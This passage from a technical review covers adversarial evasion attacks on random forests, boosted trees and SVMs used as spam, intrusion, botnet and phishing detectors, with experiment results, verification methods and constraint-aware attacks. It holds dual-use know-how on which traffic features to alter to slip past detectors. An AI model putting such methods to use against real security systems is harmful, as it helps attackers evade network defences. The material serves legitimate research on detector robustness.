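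The score is constant within a box, so the smallest change that reaches a box stops just inside its nearest edge. The distance therefore depends only on the split variables. For L∞, the program minimises one extra variable, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

A forest needs such variables for every tree, and one label constraint that adds up the leaves of all the trees. The program's size grows in proportion to the forest's, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. The solver divides the possibilities into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a closer row than the closest one found so far.

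Extra constraints can exclude some rows that no real object could produce. Suppose three yes/no features record whether a connection uses TCP, UDP or ICMP. Exactly one of them must be 1, so the constraint p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 2 requires exactly two of the three "below 0.5" tests to be true. Even with such constraints, the result may not be a realisable attack.

### A faster greedy search

For large ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues also gave an approximate method that tries to change as few features as possible. It repeatedly makes the single feature change that moves the score furthest toward the opposite label, until the label flips.

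Symbolic prediction finds the best single-feature change without running every candidate row through the whole ensemble, which would be too slow with thousands of trees. It goes through each tree once, exploring only the branches that the row could reach by changing at most one feature. At each leaf it records the feature that would have to change, the range of values that would bring the row to that leaf, and the effect on the tree's output. Combining these records across the trees gives the best change.

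The greedy method can miss the smallest set of changes. Suppose a malicious row has three yes/no features, q, r and s, all set to yes. Two identical trees vote malicious if q or r is yes, and a third votes malicious if s is yes. Changing s flips one vote immediately, while changing q or r alone flips none, so the greedy method starts with s. It then has to change both q and r to flip a second vote, for a total of three changes. Changing only q and r would have flipped two votes with two changes.

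The method is fast enough to produce altered rows in bulk, and Kantchelian and colleagues used more than 11 million of them to train a hardened boosted ensemble.

### Forests and SVMs on handwritten digits

They tested seven classifiers on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, using 11,876 for training and 1,990 for testing. Each image has 784 features, one for the brightness of each pixel. They then took 100 test images that all seven classifiers had labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would cause a misclassification.

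| Model | Test error | Search for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | 0.25% | best effort |
| RBF-SVM | 0.25% | best effort |

The random forest tied for the lowest error, but it and the boosted trees were the easiest models to evade by all four distances (L0, L1, L2 and L∞). Tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough. The RBF-SVM appeared to be the hardest to evade, although its error rate differed from the forest's by only one image in 1,990. Even the two logistic regression models, which made several times as many errors as the forest, took larger changes to evade. The L1-penalised one was clearly the easier of the two to evade because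 its weights were concentrated on fewer pixels, which matches the spam experiments' finding about uneven weights.

The comparison is biased in the SVM's favour, however. The exact search finds the smallest evading change for the forest, but for the SVM Kantchelian and colleagues had to use gradient descent and, for L0, a search that changed one feature at a time. These searches may miss the smallest change and find a larger one, so they can overstate the SVM's robustness but never understate it. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors had already shown that a gradient search can get stuck where the score is flat.

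Later work suggests that weak attacks do not fully explain the SVM's result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked SVMs and related models with a gradient method that adapts its step size, and used a gradient-free attack to check for misleading gradients. On image data, these models generally lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary neural networks as the attack budget grew. But robustness depends on the kernel and its settings. Yadav and colleagues cite one study that found Gaussian (RBF) SVMs were not robust, and another in which adjusting the kernel's smoothness made them substantially harder to evade. They did not test forests.

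A second limitation is that every pixel in the data can change independently, which is seldom true of the features of a file or a network connection. Reviewers for ICML, the conference that published the work in 2016, also questioned how far results from one image data set would generalise. One suspected that the boosted trees were easy to evade because they relied on only a few pixels, whereas the SVM's kernel compares whole images. The reviewer asked what would happen on a data set with few features, such as German credit records, where the ensemble might use them all more evenly.

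### Distances on tabular data

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) made the search for the smallest change much faster. The method represents each row by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. It starts from a row that the forest already labels differently from the original and replaces one leaf in the tuple at a time. Each new tuple must describe a possible row that still gets a different label from the original and is closer to it than the previous row.

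In the three-tree forest, the attacker might start from (0.20, 0.10), which all three trees classify as benign. Among the rows that reach the same three leaves, (0.50, 0.30) is the closest to the original row, (0.55, 0.90). If tree C's vote switches back to malicious, x₂ can return to 0.90, and the two remaining benign votes still form a majority. The new row, (0.50, 0.90), is 0.05 from the original. The search stops there because switching tree A or tree B as well would make the forest classify the row as malicious again.

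One replacement can change several features at once, which helps the search get past places where no single feature change would bring the row closer. It can still stop too early, so Zhang and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1 and compared the method with the exact search on standard random forests. The table gives the average smallest L∞ change over 100 test rows for their six tabular data sets:

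| Data set | Features | Trees | Test accuracy | Exact distance | Fast distance | Exact time per row | Fast time per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 97.4% | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.008 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 25 | 77.5% | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.054 s | 0.002 s |
| ijcnn | 22 | 100 | 91.9% | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.338 s | 0.003 s |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 94.8% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.63 s | 0.023 s |
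| Forest cover type | 54 | 160 | 74.5% | 0.048 | 0.048 | 72.2 s | 0.037 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300 | 70.2% | 0.006 | 0.007 | 20.9 s | 0.011 s |

The fast search came close to the true minimum on every data set, so the difficulty of solving the problem exactly does little to protect a forest. The distances vary widely. On web spam, the data set closest to the subject of this report, an average change of 0.2% of each feature's range was enough to change the label assigned by a forest with 94.8% accuracy. This result does not show whether real web pages with those feature values exist.

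Zhang and colleagues also measured the smallest L2 changes that fool these forests. On the cover-type data, the average was 0.055, slightly above the L∞ average of 0.048. Any successful change must alter at least one feature by the L∞ minimum or more, so one feature typically accounted for most of the smallest L2 change.

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, used the exact search on forests and on XGBoost models trained on the same data. The average smallest L∞ distances for their tabular data sets were:

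| Data set | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| HIGGS | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Prostate | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Road safety | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Sensorless | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Vehicle | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Web spam | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The forest was at least as hard to evade as XGBoost on all eight tabular data sets, but easier to evade on the two image data sets, which supports the reviewers' doubts about generalising from images. These figures are rough because Cascioli and colleagues limited the forests in the exact search to 25 trees to keep the running time manageable, and on six of the tabular data sets the six-hour limit expired with 61% to 94% of the rows still unprocessed. However, Zhang and colleagues' exact results also suggest that forests are harder to evade, with larger average distances for forests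 than for boosted trees on five of their six tabular data sets.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, asked how large an L∞ change an attacker would need to flip about 10% of the rows that a forest classifies correctly. They then tuned new forests for both accuracy and robustness and attacked them with changes of that size:

| Data set | Size of change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
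|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 73% | 70% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97% | 86% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92% | 83% |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 | 58% | 41% |
| Adult (census income) | 0.0033 | 85% | 84% |
| Fraud detection | 0.00015 | 77% | 10% |

German credit, the reviewer's example, needed the largest change of the six. But one forest's distances can be a poor guide to another's. In the fraud data, a change that flipped about a tenth of the correctly classified rows in the first forest flipped nearly all of them in the second. The malware forest was only 58% accurate before the attack, so its result may not apply to a useful detector.

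These authors did not measure an SVM in the same way, and neither did Zhang's team or Cascioli's. The finding that an RBF-SVM is harder to evade than a forest, measured by smallest distance, therefore rests on the digit images.

### The same few features

Cascioli and colleagues attacked thousands of rows per model and found that the smallest successful changes repeatedly involved the same features. In the web-spam and handwritten-digit models they examined, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the evading rows.

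To speed up later searches, the method first attacks a few hundred rows, then varies only the features that changed most often and holds the others fixed. Holding a feature fixed makes some branches unreachable, so the method can remove them and search a smaller ensemble. A row that evades the smaller ensemble also evades the full one, because it cannot reach the removed branches.

Across all experiments, the reduced searches could change 19.1% of the features on average and failed to find an existing evading row only 6.4% of the time. But the changes they found were often larger than necessary. For the web-spam forest, the average distance doubled from 0.003 to 0.006.

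*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts a forest's decision into a logical formula. The formula can be used to compute the fewest features that must change to flip the decision, and every way to flip it by changing that many. For the row (0.55, 0.90) in the three-tree forest, changing x₁ alone can flip the decision, and no other single feature can. A list of these features shows a defender where a forest is weakest. Even when a forest draws a random subset of features at each split, many of its trees may still depend on the same few features.

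### Proving that no nearby row evades

Robustness verification tries to prove that no row within a given distance of the original gets a different label, which a failed attack cannot show. For the row (0.55, 0.90) and an L∞ distance of 0.04, x₁ stays above 0.50 and x₂ stays above 0.30, so trees A and C always vote malicious and tree B's vote can't change the label.

Finding each tree's worst vote separately and adding up the votes is safe but can be far too pessimistic. If one tree votes benign only when x₁ is at most 0.50 and another only when x₁ is above 0.60, the sum counts both benign votes, though no row could produce both.

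Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, used a graph to account for such conflicts. Each leaf is a point in the graph, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if some row can reach both. A set with one leaf from each tree, all joined to one another, represents a possible outcome for the whole forest. Checking pairs is enough because leaves are boxes, and if every pair of boxes overlaps, they all share a region. Verifying a row means showing that no such set within the allowed distance gives the wrong label.

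Listing all the sets is exact but slow. Merging the trees in small groups is a faster way to bound the worst score, and this bound gives a distance within which the row is guaranteed to be safe. An attack gives a distance at or above the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues compared all three on boosted trees provided by Chen and colleagues. On the ijcnn data, the average guaranteed distance was 0.027, the exact minimum was 0.031 and the fast attack's distance was 0.033. The guarantee was much weaker on web spam, at 0.0002 compared with an exact minimum of 0.0008.

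*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), by Devos, Meert and Davis, searches the same kind of graph and can also produce evading rows. Cascioli and colleagues used its method to search for the most confident wrong label within a limit on the size of the change, rather than for the nearest evading row, so its changes were nearly as large as the limit allowed. On the web-spam forest they averaged 0.058 with a limit of 0.06, although the exact search had found changes averaging 0.003.

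Forests generally take longer to verify than boosted trees. Cascioli and colleagues and Gerlach and colleagues both found this, as did Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019). *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) saves some of this time by verifying boosted ensembles with a special structure, but it does not cover ordinary random forests.

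Exact measurements also help show whether adding trees makes a forest harder to evade. Gerlach and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 125 and found little or no effect once there were enough trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found a slight improvement with more trees in a vehicle-collision task. Tree depth mattered more, and forests with deeper trees tended to be easier to evade on the larger or more complex data sets, perhaps because the extra splits put more thresholds close to each row.

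### A forest that is hard to evade

The smallest change that fools a random forest is not always small. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest of 100 trees on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. The forest used 82 features. The simulated attacker could change 42 of them, such as the size and timing of the packets it sent, but not the server's responses or the protocol fields.

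The budgets applied to standardised logarithms of the features. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker could multiply a typical feature by about 1.9, and with a budget of 0.5, by about 5. One attack, written for trees, tried values just above and below the forest's thresholds. The forest still detected 99.7% of the altered malicious rows at the smaller budget and 99.3% at the larger one. Zaro also ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search under the same restrictions, in case the other attacks had missed combinations of changes, and the results confirmed the forest's robustness.

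Part of the reason is probably that trees relying on the 40 fixed features still vote the same way. If x₁ were fixed in the three-tree forest, no change to x₂ could change how the forest classifies the row (0.55, 0.90).

The threshold may also affect how large a change the attacker needs. The other experiments in this section used a majority vote, but Zaro set the threshold to give an FPR of 1%. The forest separated the two classes almost perfectly, so this threshold was probably well below half the votes. If one malicious vote out of three were enough to flag a row, the attacker would have to flip all three trees to disguise (0.55, 0.90). The smallest L∞ change would then rise from 0.05 to 0.60, because x₂ would have to fall to 0.30. A detector with poorer separation could not lower its threshold so far without flagging many more benign rows.

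The random split also made the task easier, since nearly identical connections from the same attack could appear in both the training and test data. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the forest still detected 98.5% of altered rows under the strongest attack tried at budgets up to 0.2, with an FPR of 1.6%. The forest did worse on entirely new kinds of attack, even when nobody had altered the traffic to evade detection. When Zaro left one attack family at a time out of the training data, it detected an average of only 76.2% of the missing family's traffic.

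## Eleven intrusion detectors under the same attacks

Few experiments test an SVM, a random forest and a bagged ensemble on the same altered rows. Alhajjar and colleagues trained eleven classifiers, including these three, on two public data sets of network traffic. They then altered the malicious test rows in four ways and counted how many each classifier labeled benign.

### Two data sets and four attacks

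NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1990s traffic collection, and its normal traffic no longer resembles that of a modern network. UNSW-NB15 is more than fifteen years newer. Alhajjar and colleagues turned categories such as the protocol into yes/no columns and scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. The processed datasets had about 120 features for NSL-KDD and 196 for UNSW-NB15.

The attacker could change only 29 features in NSL-KDD and 23 in UNSW-NB15. The protocol, for example, stayed fixed because changing it would break the connection. In NSL-KDD, the changeable values could only rise, since a sender can add empty packets but may break something by removing full ones. The shares of connections to the same service and to different services still had to add up to 1. In UNSW-NB15, a few values, such as the sender's transmission rate, could also fall.

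Within these rules, the attacker could make changes of any size. Alhajjar and colleagues saw no need to keep them small, because a person notices a large change less easily in a row of traffic statistics than in a picture. Their evasion rates therefore can't be compared with other researchers' measurements of the smallest change needed to evade a forest.

The four attacks were:

- **Genetic.** The attack keeps a population of 100 variants of a malicious row, mixes their values, changes some at random and favours the most successful, for up to 1,000 generations.
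- **Particle swarm.** A swarm of 200 variants moves through the feature space. Each is drawn towards the best position it has found and the best that any of them has found.
- **Generative network.** One neural network learns to alter malicious rows while a second learns to label them, and each trains on the other's output.
- **Random.** The attack changes up to 15 features at random, repeats this 250 times per row and keeps the best result, so it is stronger than a single dose of random noise.

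The genetic and swarm attacks used a vote of four models to measure success: an SVM, a decision tree, a naive Bayes model (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent) and a nearest-neighbour model (which labels a row by the most similar training rows). The vote averages the models' probabilities. If the four probabilities that a row is benign are 0.9, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the row passes as benign, although two of the models classify it as malicious. The generative network's training also used a voting classifier.

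The SVM was one of the direct targets, while the forest and the bagged ensemble faced only transfer attacks, so any comparison among the three has to allow for this difference.

### Results on the older traffic

The table gives evasion rates on NSL-KDD, in percent. Gradient boosting is the method that XGBoost uses.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Genetic | Swarm | Generative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
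| SVM | 35.8 | 99.95 | 94.4 | 85.9 | 46.4 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | 46.4 | 34.0 | 85.9 | 45.5 |
| Bagging | 28.8 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 41.6 |
| Decision tree | 46.9 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 32.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 66.0 | 33.5 |
| Logistic regression | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Average of all eleven | 36.8 | 65.9 | 57.1 | 66.4 | 58.3 |

More than a third of the malicious rows passed before anyone altered them. The NSL-KDD test set contains kinds of attack that are missing from its training set, and Alhajjar and colleagues made no attempt to tune the classifiers. The rates under attack therefore overstate what the alterations achieved. A better measure is the share of previously detected rows that an attack must have turned, which is at least

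(rate after − rate before) / (100 − rate before)

For the genetic attack, this gives evasion rates of 99.9% against the SVM, 38% against bagging and 14% against the forest. For the generative network, the rates are 78%, 46% and 77%. The forest's apparent strength against the genetic attack did not extend to the generative network, which evaded the forest and the SVM about equally often.

The swarm attack lowered the evasion rate against gradient boosting from 32% to 1%, and against the forest it did slightly worse than no attack. It had altered rows that already evaded detection, and the changes helped against the four voting models but not against these two. An attacker who could check the results would have left those rows unchanged.

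Alhajjar and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, so the classifiers can't be compared at equal rates. The published accuracies don't help, because at least one conflicts with the number of missed attacks. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the eleven, missed about 5,090 malicious rows, but its stated accuracy of 79.7% would allow only about 4,600 errors of any kind on the whole test set.

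### Results on the newer traffic

On UNSW-NB15 the same classifiers started from a much better position, which makes the damage easier to read:

| Classifier | Unaltered | Genetic | Swarm | Generative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.4 | 98.9 | 96.9 | 22.0 | 77.7 |
| Random forest | 0.6 | 31.3 | 9.6 | 30.6 | 46.0 |
| Bagging | 2.9 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Decision tree | 0.1 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
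| Gradient boosting | 0.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Logistic regression | 2.5 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 88.8 |
| Average of all eleven | 5.0 | 73.7 | 63.2 | 49.9 | 63.2 |

Alhajjar and colleagues wrote that the ensembles were more resilient on average on NSL-KDD, and their figures for that data set support this. The forest, bagging and gradient boosting let through an average of 44% of the rows across the four attacks, compared with 69% for the other eight classifiers. On UNSW-NB15, the three ensembles let through more than the rest, 76% compared with 57%. Alhajjar and colleagues did not extend their claim to this newer data set, where they noted that tree-based detectors were easy to fool.

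The paper advised against using SVMs and decision trees in intrusion detectors. Both models were in the vote that guided the attacks, so they were likely to do badly. Bagging did as badly as either on UNSW-NB15, even though it was not in the vote.

No attack got more than 46% of the rows past the random forest, while every attack got at least 95% past each of the other tree-based models (the single tree, bagging and gradient boosting). Alhajjar and colleagues did not settle the cause, but it may be how the models choose features. By default in the software library they used, the other three models can test any feature at any split. If one or two changeable features separate the classes well, nearly every tree will rely on them. A random forest with the library's default setting considers only 14 of the 196 features at each split, so any given feature is available at the first split in about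 one tree in 14. Smutz and Stavrou's SVM ensembles showed a similar contrast between sampling rows and sampling features.

The single tree in the vote was also very small. Each split had to reduce the entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are, by at least 0.1 across the whole training set. With two classes the entropy starts at 1 or less, so the tree could make at most ten splits. An attack that learned to cross a few of its thresholds would probably also cross those of larger trees built around the same features.

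The forest's 46% is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because nobody searched for rows that would evade the forest itself. The figure came from the random attack, which did better than the genetic one, so the rows that scored best with the four voting models were not the best ones for evading the forest.

The SVM did far worse here than the one in Kantchelian and colleagues' digit experiment, where an RBF-SVM looked harder to evade than a forest. That experiment measured the smallest successful change, whereas here the changes had no size limit. The SVM's γ of 0.01 may also have mattered. The 23 changeable features run from 0 to 1, so an altered row lies at most √23 from the original, and the kernel value between them is at least exp(−0.23), or 0.79. The score therefore changes gradually across the whole region the attacker can reach, without the flat areas that can stall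 a search.

### Random forests that look for botnets

Botnet detectors look for traffic between infected machines (bots) and the server that controls them. *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples* (Apruzzese and Colajanni, 2018) found that slight changes to this traffic were enough to evade a random forest. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019) tested several defences against the same kinds of change.

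They trained a separate forest for each of six botnet families in CTU-13, a collection of traffic from a Czech university. Each row summarised one connection, or flow, in 20 features. They then increased up to four quantities in the malicious test flows (duration, bytes sent, bytes received and packets) by fixed amounts, from one unit up to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets. The attack used no search and no feedback from the forest.

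Even so, the average detection rate fell from 96.8% to 25.7%. Averaged over the different combinations of features, it never exceeded 45% for any size of change and fell as low as 11%.

One reason may be that these features depend on one another. Apruzzese and colleagues recalculated the dependent features after each change, so altering four quantities could change nine of the 20 features. For example, adding just one second to a 0.09-second flow of 264 bytes and four packets lowers the bytes per second from 2,933 to 242 and the packets per second from 44 to 3.7. Such side effects hindered the attacker with PDFrate, but they may have helped here.

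Zaro's network forest, by contrast, still detected more than 99% of altered rows. It used different data and a different threshold from the botnet forests, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

Apruzzese and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged flows that are malicious, instead of the FPR. If their test sets had 20 benign flows for each malicious one, as their training sets did, the original precision of 97.7% corresponds to an FPR of about 0.11%. The attack did not change the FPR, but it would have lowered precision to about 92% because there would be far fewer correct detections and the same number of false alarms.

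| Forest | Detection, unaltered | Detection, altered | Precision, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 25.7% | 97.7% |
| Retrained with some altered flows | 97.0% | 49.9% | not reported |
| Distilled | 97.5% | 51.5% | 98.0% |
| Trained without the four altered features | 89.7% | not reported | 85.0% |

Distillation trains a second forest on the first one's vote shares. A flow that 69 of 100 trees classify as malicious gets the label 0.69 instead of 1. Distillation doubled detection under attack without visibly worsening performance on unaltered traffic, but the distilled forest still missed almost half of the altered flows.

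On the same assumption about the test sets, removing the four features raises the number of false alarms from roughly 1,100 to 7,900 per million benign flows, an FPR of about 0.8%. The removal might not have stopped the attack, since the list of removed features does not include the rates and totals that depend on those four.

An attacker who learns from the detector does better still. In Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks*, a program learns by trial and error which feature to increase next, by at most two units at a time. It earns a reward when a flow gets past the detector. The targets were again random forests for individual botnet families, from the CTU data and from a second collection called BOTNET. They detected more than 99% of unaltered malicious flows. The table shows the evasion rates of the better-known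 of the two learning methods, double deep Q-learning:

| Attempts allowed per flow | CTU | BOTNET |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 40.5% |
| 80 | 99% | 96% |

On the CTU data the attack needed only 2.4 attempts on average. The figures for a single attempt are meant to represent an attacker who can't see the detector's output, but the attack program had already been trained against a random forest for the same network. A real outsider would first have to build a similar detector to train against.

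Apruzzese and colleagues then added the evasive flows to the training data. On ordinary traffic in the CTU data, detection stayed at 99.3%, but precision fell from 99.1% to 98.4%. With 20 benign flows per malicious one, that means the false positive rate rose from about 0.05% to 0.08%. They concluded that the retraining did not harm performance on ordinary traffic. Both rates are low, but a busy network would have to deal with nearly twice as many false alarms.

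### Could the altered rows be real traffic?

In all these experiments the researchers edited rows of numbers. They chose the changes with real traffic in mind, but did not send such traffic and check that a detector would compute the same numbers from it. Some of the edited rows may describe traffic that cannot exist. Several of the 2019 combinations add as many as 100 packets to a flow without changing the number of bytes sent and received, although every internet packet carries a header of at least 20 bytes.

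elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, make the general case against such results. They drew up a tree of everything an attacker would have to accomplish and reviewed attacks published since 2022. An outsider has no access to the row of features, which exists only inside the detector. To change it, the attacker must change packets and predict what the detector will compute from them, which requires knowing its features and how it processes them. Some features are out of reach, such as the size and timing of the victim's replies. Others are tied together: nobody can lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. The altered traffic also has to obey the network's rules and still do its harmful job.

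Attackers would also struggle to get feedback, because an intrusion detector, unlike PDFrate's public website, shows its output only to the people who run the network. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker with enough access to read that output would hardly need an elaborate evasion attack.

Three approaches might work in practice, according to elShehaby and Matrawy, but each has a drawback. An attacker can change the traffic blindly, but this may make it easier to detect, much as the swarm attack did with gradient boosting. An attacker can also try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but these are unreliable and take a long time to collect. The third approach is to train a surrogate. Debicha and colleagues did this in a botnet attack, but they assumed that the attacker had half of the detector's training data, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic.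 elShehaby and Matrawy still accept that all three kinds of attack could be dangerous.

Their objections apply to some of the botnet tests more than others. A bot's owner usually controls the machines at both ends of the conversation, so the owner can change the replies too. The fixed increments used in 2019 required no feedback and still hid about three quarters of the flows. The attacker did need to guess which features mattered, but duration, bytes and packets are obvious guesses for a detector that works on flows. It is much harder to argue that the eighty-attempt attack is a realistic threat.

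In the test of eleven detectors, the attacker's main difficulty was obtaining the feature set and suitable training data needed to build the voting models. The attacker never had to query the forest or the bagged ensemble.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining protects a detector. They trained two kinds of neural network and a linear SVM on a 2018 traffic collection and attacked them with gradients, altering the whole test set. With up-to-date gradients all three lost a lot of accuracy, the SVM most of all. When the attack used gradients from before the latest daily retraining, accuracy stayed above 90%, even though the new training data contained no altered rows.

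This effect is surprisingly strong for a linear SVM, since attacks on one usually transfer well to another trained on similar data. The dataset may explain part of it, because the 2018 collection contains different kinds of attack on different days. One day's retraining could therefore move the decision boundary further than it would on a network whose traffic changes slowly. The attack might also lose less effectiveness if the attacker retrained a surrogate every day. elShehaby and Matrawy did not test random forests or bagged ensembles.

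### Attacks that respect the constraints

Evasion attacks can succeed even when they have to produce valid rows, so unrealistic rows are not the only reason for high evasion rates. In *Evading Botnet Detection*, Geiginger and Zseby (2024) attacked a random forest and an SVM that use only features visible in encrypted traffic. They checked whether every altered row was consistent with traffic statistics and protocol rules and was still a valid example of bot traffic. Changing only a few basic features significantly reduced both classifiers' detection on two data sets.

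The study used two attacks with different weaknesses. HopSkipJump, which estimates where the decision boundary lies by querying the detector many times, produced plausible rows that generally failed to transfer to other models. The fast gradient sign attack, which shifts every feature along the slope of a model's loss, transferred better but pushed values far outside the normal range for botnet traffic. An attacker who cannot query the detector and must avoid looking unusual would have trouble with both.

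Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a tool named AURORA that runs attacks with and without constraints. Their target was CatBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, trained to detect intrusions from four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. Its FPR on unaltered traffic was 2.15%. They used 1,000 test rows, of which the model classified 737 as malicious, and had the attacks try to make those look benign:

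| Attack | Constraints | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM, written for tabular data | yes | 84.5% |
| HopSkipJump | yes | 48.3% |
| HopSkipJump | no | 100% |
| Boundary attack | yes | 12.2% |
| Boundary attack | no | 100% |

A connection has exactly one state, which the data record as a 1 in one column and 0 in the others. Without constraints, HopSkipJump produced invalid rows, with values as high as 247,739 in these columns. Forcing the rows to be valid eliminated about half of its successes, but the detector remained vulnerable because A2PM produced valid rows from the start and evaded it most of the time.

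AURORA combines the results into a score from 0 to 100:

100 − (evasion rate + rate of changed labels + relative loss of accuracy) / 3

It heavily discounts the first two terms for rows that are invalid or far from the original. CatBoost scored 13 under the strongest constrained attacks. It scored 73 under the strongest unconstrained attacks because the discount reduced evasion from 100% to 0.14%. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tests only with unsuitable attacks could mistake the score of 73 for evidence of robustness.

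A valid row may still not be a realisable attack. AURORA counts a switch from one category to another as a distance of 2, and the median distance for A2PM's evasive rows was 2.04. The typical successful row therefore had a different protocol or connection state. Alhajjar and colleagues kept the protocol fixed because changing it would break the connection. The tool checks that each row has a possible protocol, but not that the same intrusion could be carried out over it.

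One of the constrained attacks also caused false alarms, an effect that studies rarely measure. When the boundary attack altered benign rows as well and aimed for any wrong label, the detector flagged 14 of the 263 rows (5.3%) that it had previously classified as benign.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) built the relations between features into the attack. For example, if total bytes must equal bytes sent plus bytes received, an attack that raises only the bytes sent by 50 violates the rule by 50. Their search looks for rows that get a wrong label, change little, and have a total violation of zero. For models with a usable gradient, they first run a gradient attack, which subtracts the violations from its objective and repairs the row after each step. A random forest has no usable gradient, so they used only the search on it.

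They did not test network traffic, SVMs or bagged ensembles, but one of their three data sets concerns security. The table shows the random forest's detection rate for the positive class before and after the attack:

| Data set | Features | Constraints | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 63 | 14 | 95.9% | 48.3% |
| Consumer credit | 28 | 9 | 64.6% | 27.5% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | 49.3% | 11.0% |

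On the phishing data, XGBoost fell further, from 97.4% to 16.3%. Evasion was therefore often possible within the constraints, although feature values that satisfy them may not correspond to a web address that someone could register and use.

Djilani and colleagues also tested the rows made to evade each model on the other models. On the phishing data, rows made for other models reduced the forest's detection rate much less than the direct search did, leaving it at 76% or higher. On the credit data, rows made for a neural network called VIME lowered the forest's detection rate to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% after the direct search. The direct search had missed many valid rows that would have evaded the forest, and an attacker could find them without querying the forest.

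## How the choice of attack changes the measured robustness

On the consumer credit data, rows made to evade another model got past the random forest more often than rows from a search aimed at the forest itself. A failed attack can mean that no evading row exists within the budget, or that the search missed one. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) ran three attacks on the same random forests and XGBoost models. XGBoost seemed almost impossible to evade under one attack but failed badly under another.

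### Four data sets and one score

The models classified phishing web addresses (48 features) and three kinds of network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10 features, from internet-connected devices) and HIKARI-2021 (83 features, from encrypted connections). Rajhans and Khawarey standardised the features and let the attacks change each feature by up to 0.30 standard deviations (an L∞ budget).

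They summarise each result with a robustness index, which the same two researchers had introduced in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026):

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to ε_max

The index is the mean accuracy over all budgets up to ε_max, here 0.30. It was calculated by measuring accuracy at ten evenly spaced budgets and joining the points with straight lines. If the index is close to the accuracy on unaltered rows, the attack barely reduced accuracy.

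Two models with the same average accuracy across budgets can perform very differently at a particular budget. Suppose one model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 98% at a budget of 0 to 0% at 0.30, while another's stays at 98% up to a budget of 0.15 and then drops to 0%. Both have an index of 0.49, but against an attacker with a budget of 0.10, the first is right 65% of the time and the second 98%.

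### How the three attacks search

All three attacks query the model and need no access to its internals. The three-tree forest from the section on smallest changes shows how they differ. Tree A votes malicious if x₁ is above 0.50, tree B if x₁ is above 0.52, and tree C if x₂ is above 0.30. All three trees vote malicious on the row (0.55, 0.90), and the attacker has to lower x₁ to 0.50 to get it classified as benign.

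**ZOO** estimates a slope from the model's scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed it for neural networks that return a score but hide their gradients. For each feature i, the attack nudges the value up and down by a tiny amount h and compares the results:

slope ≈ [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

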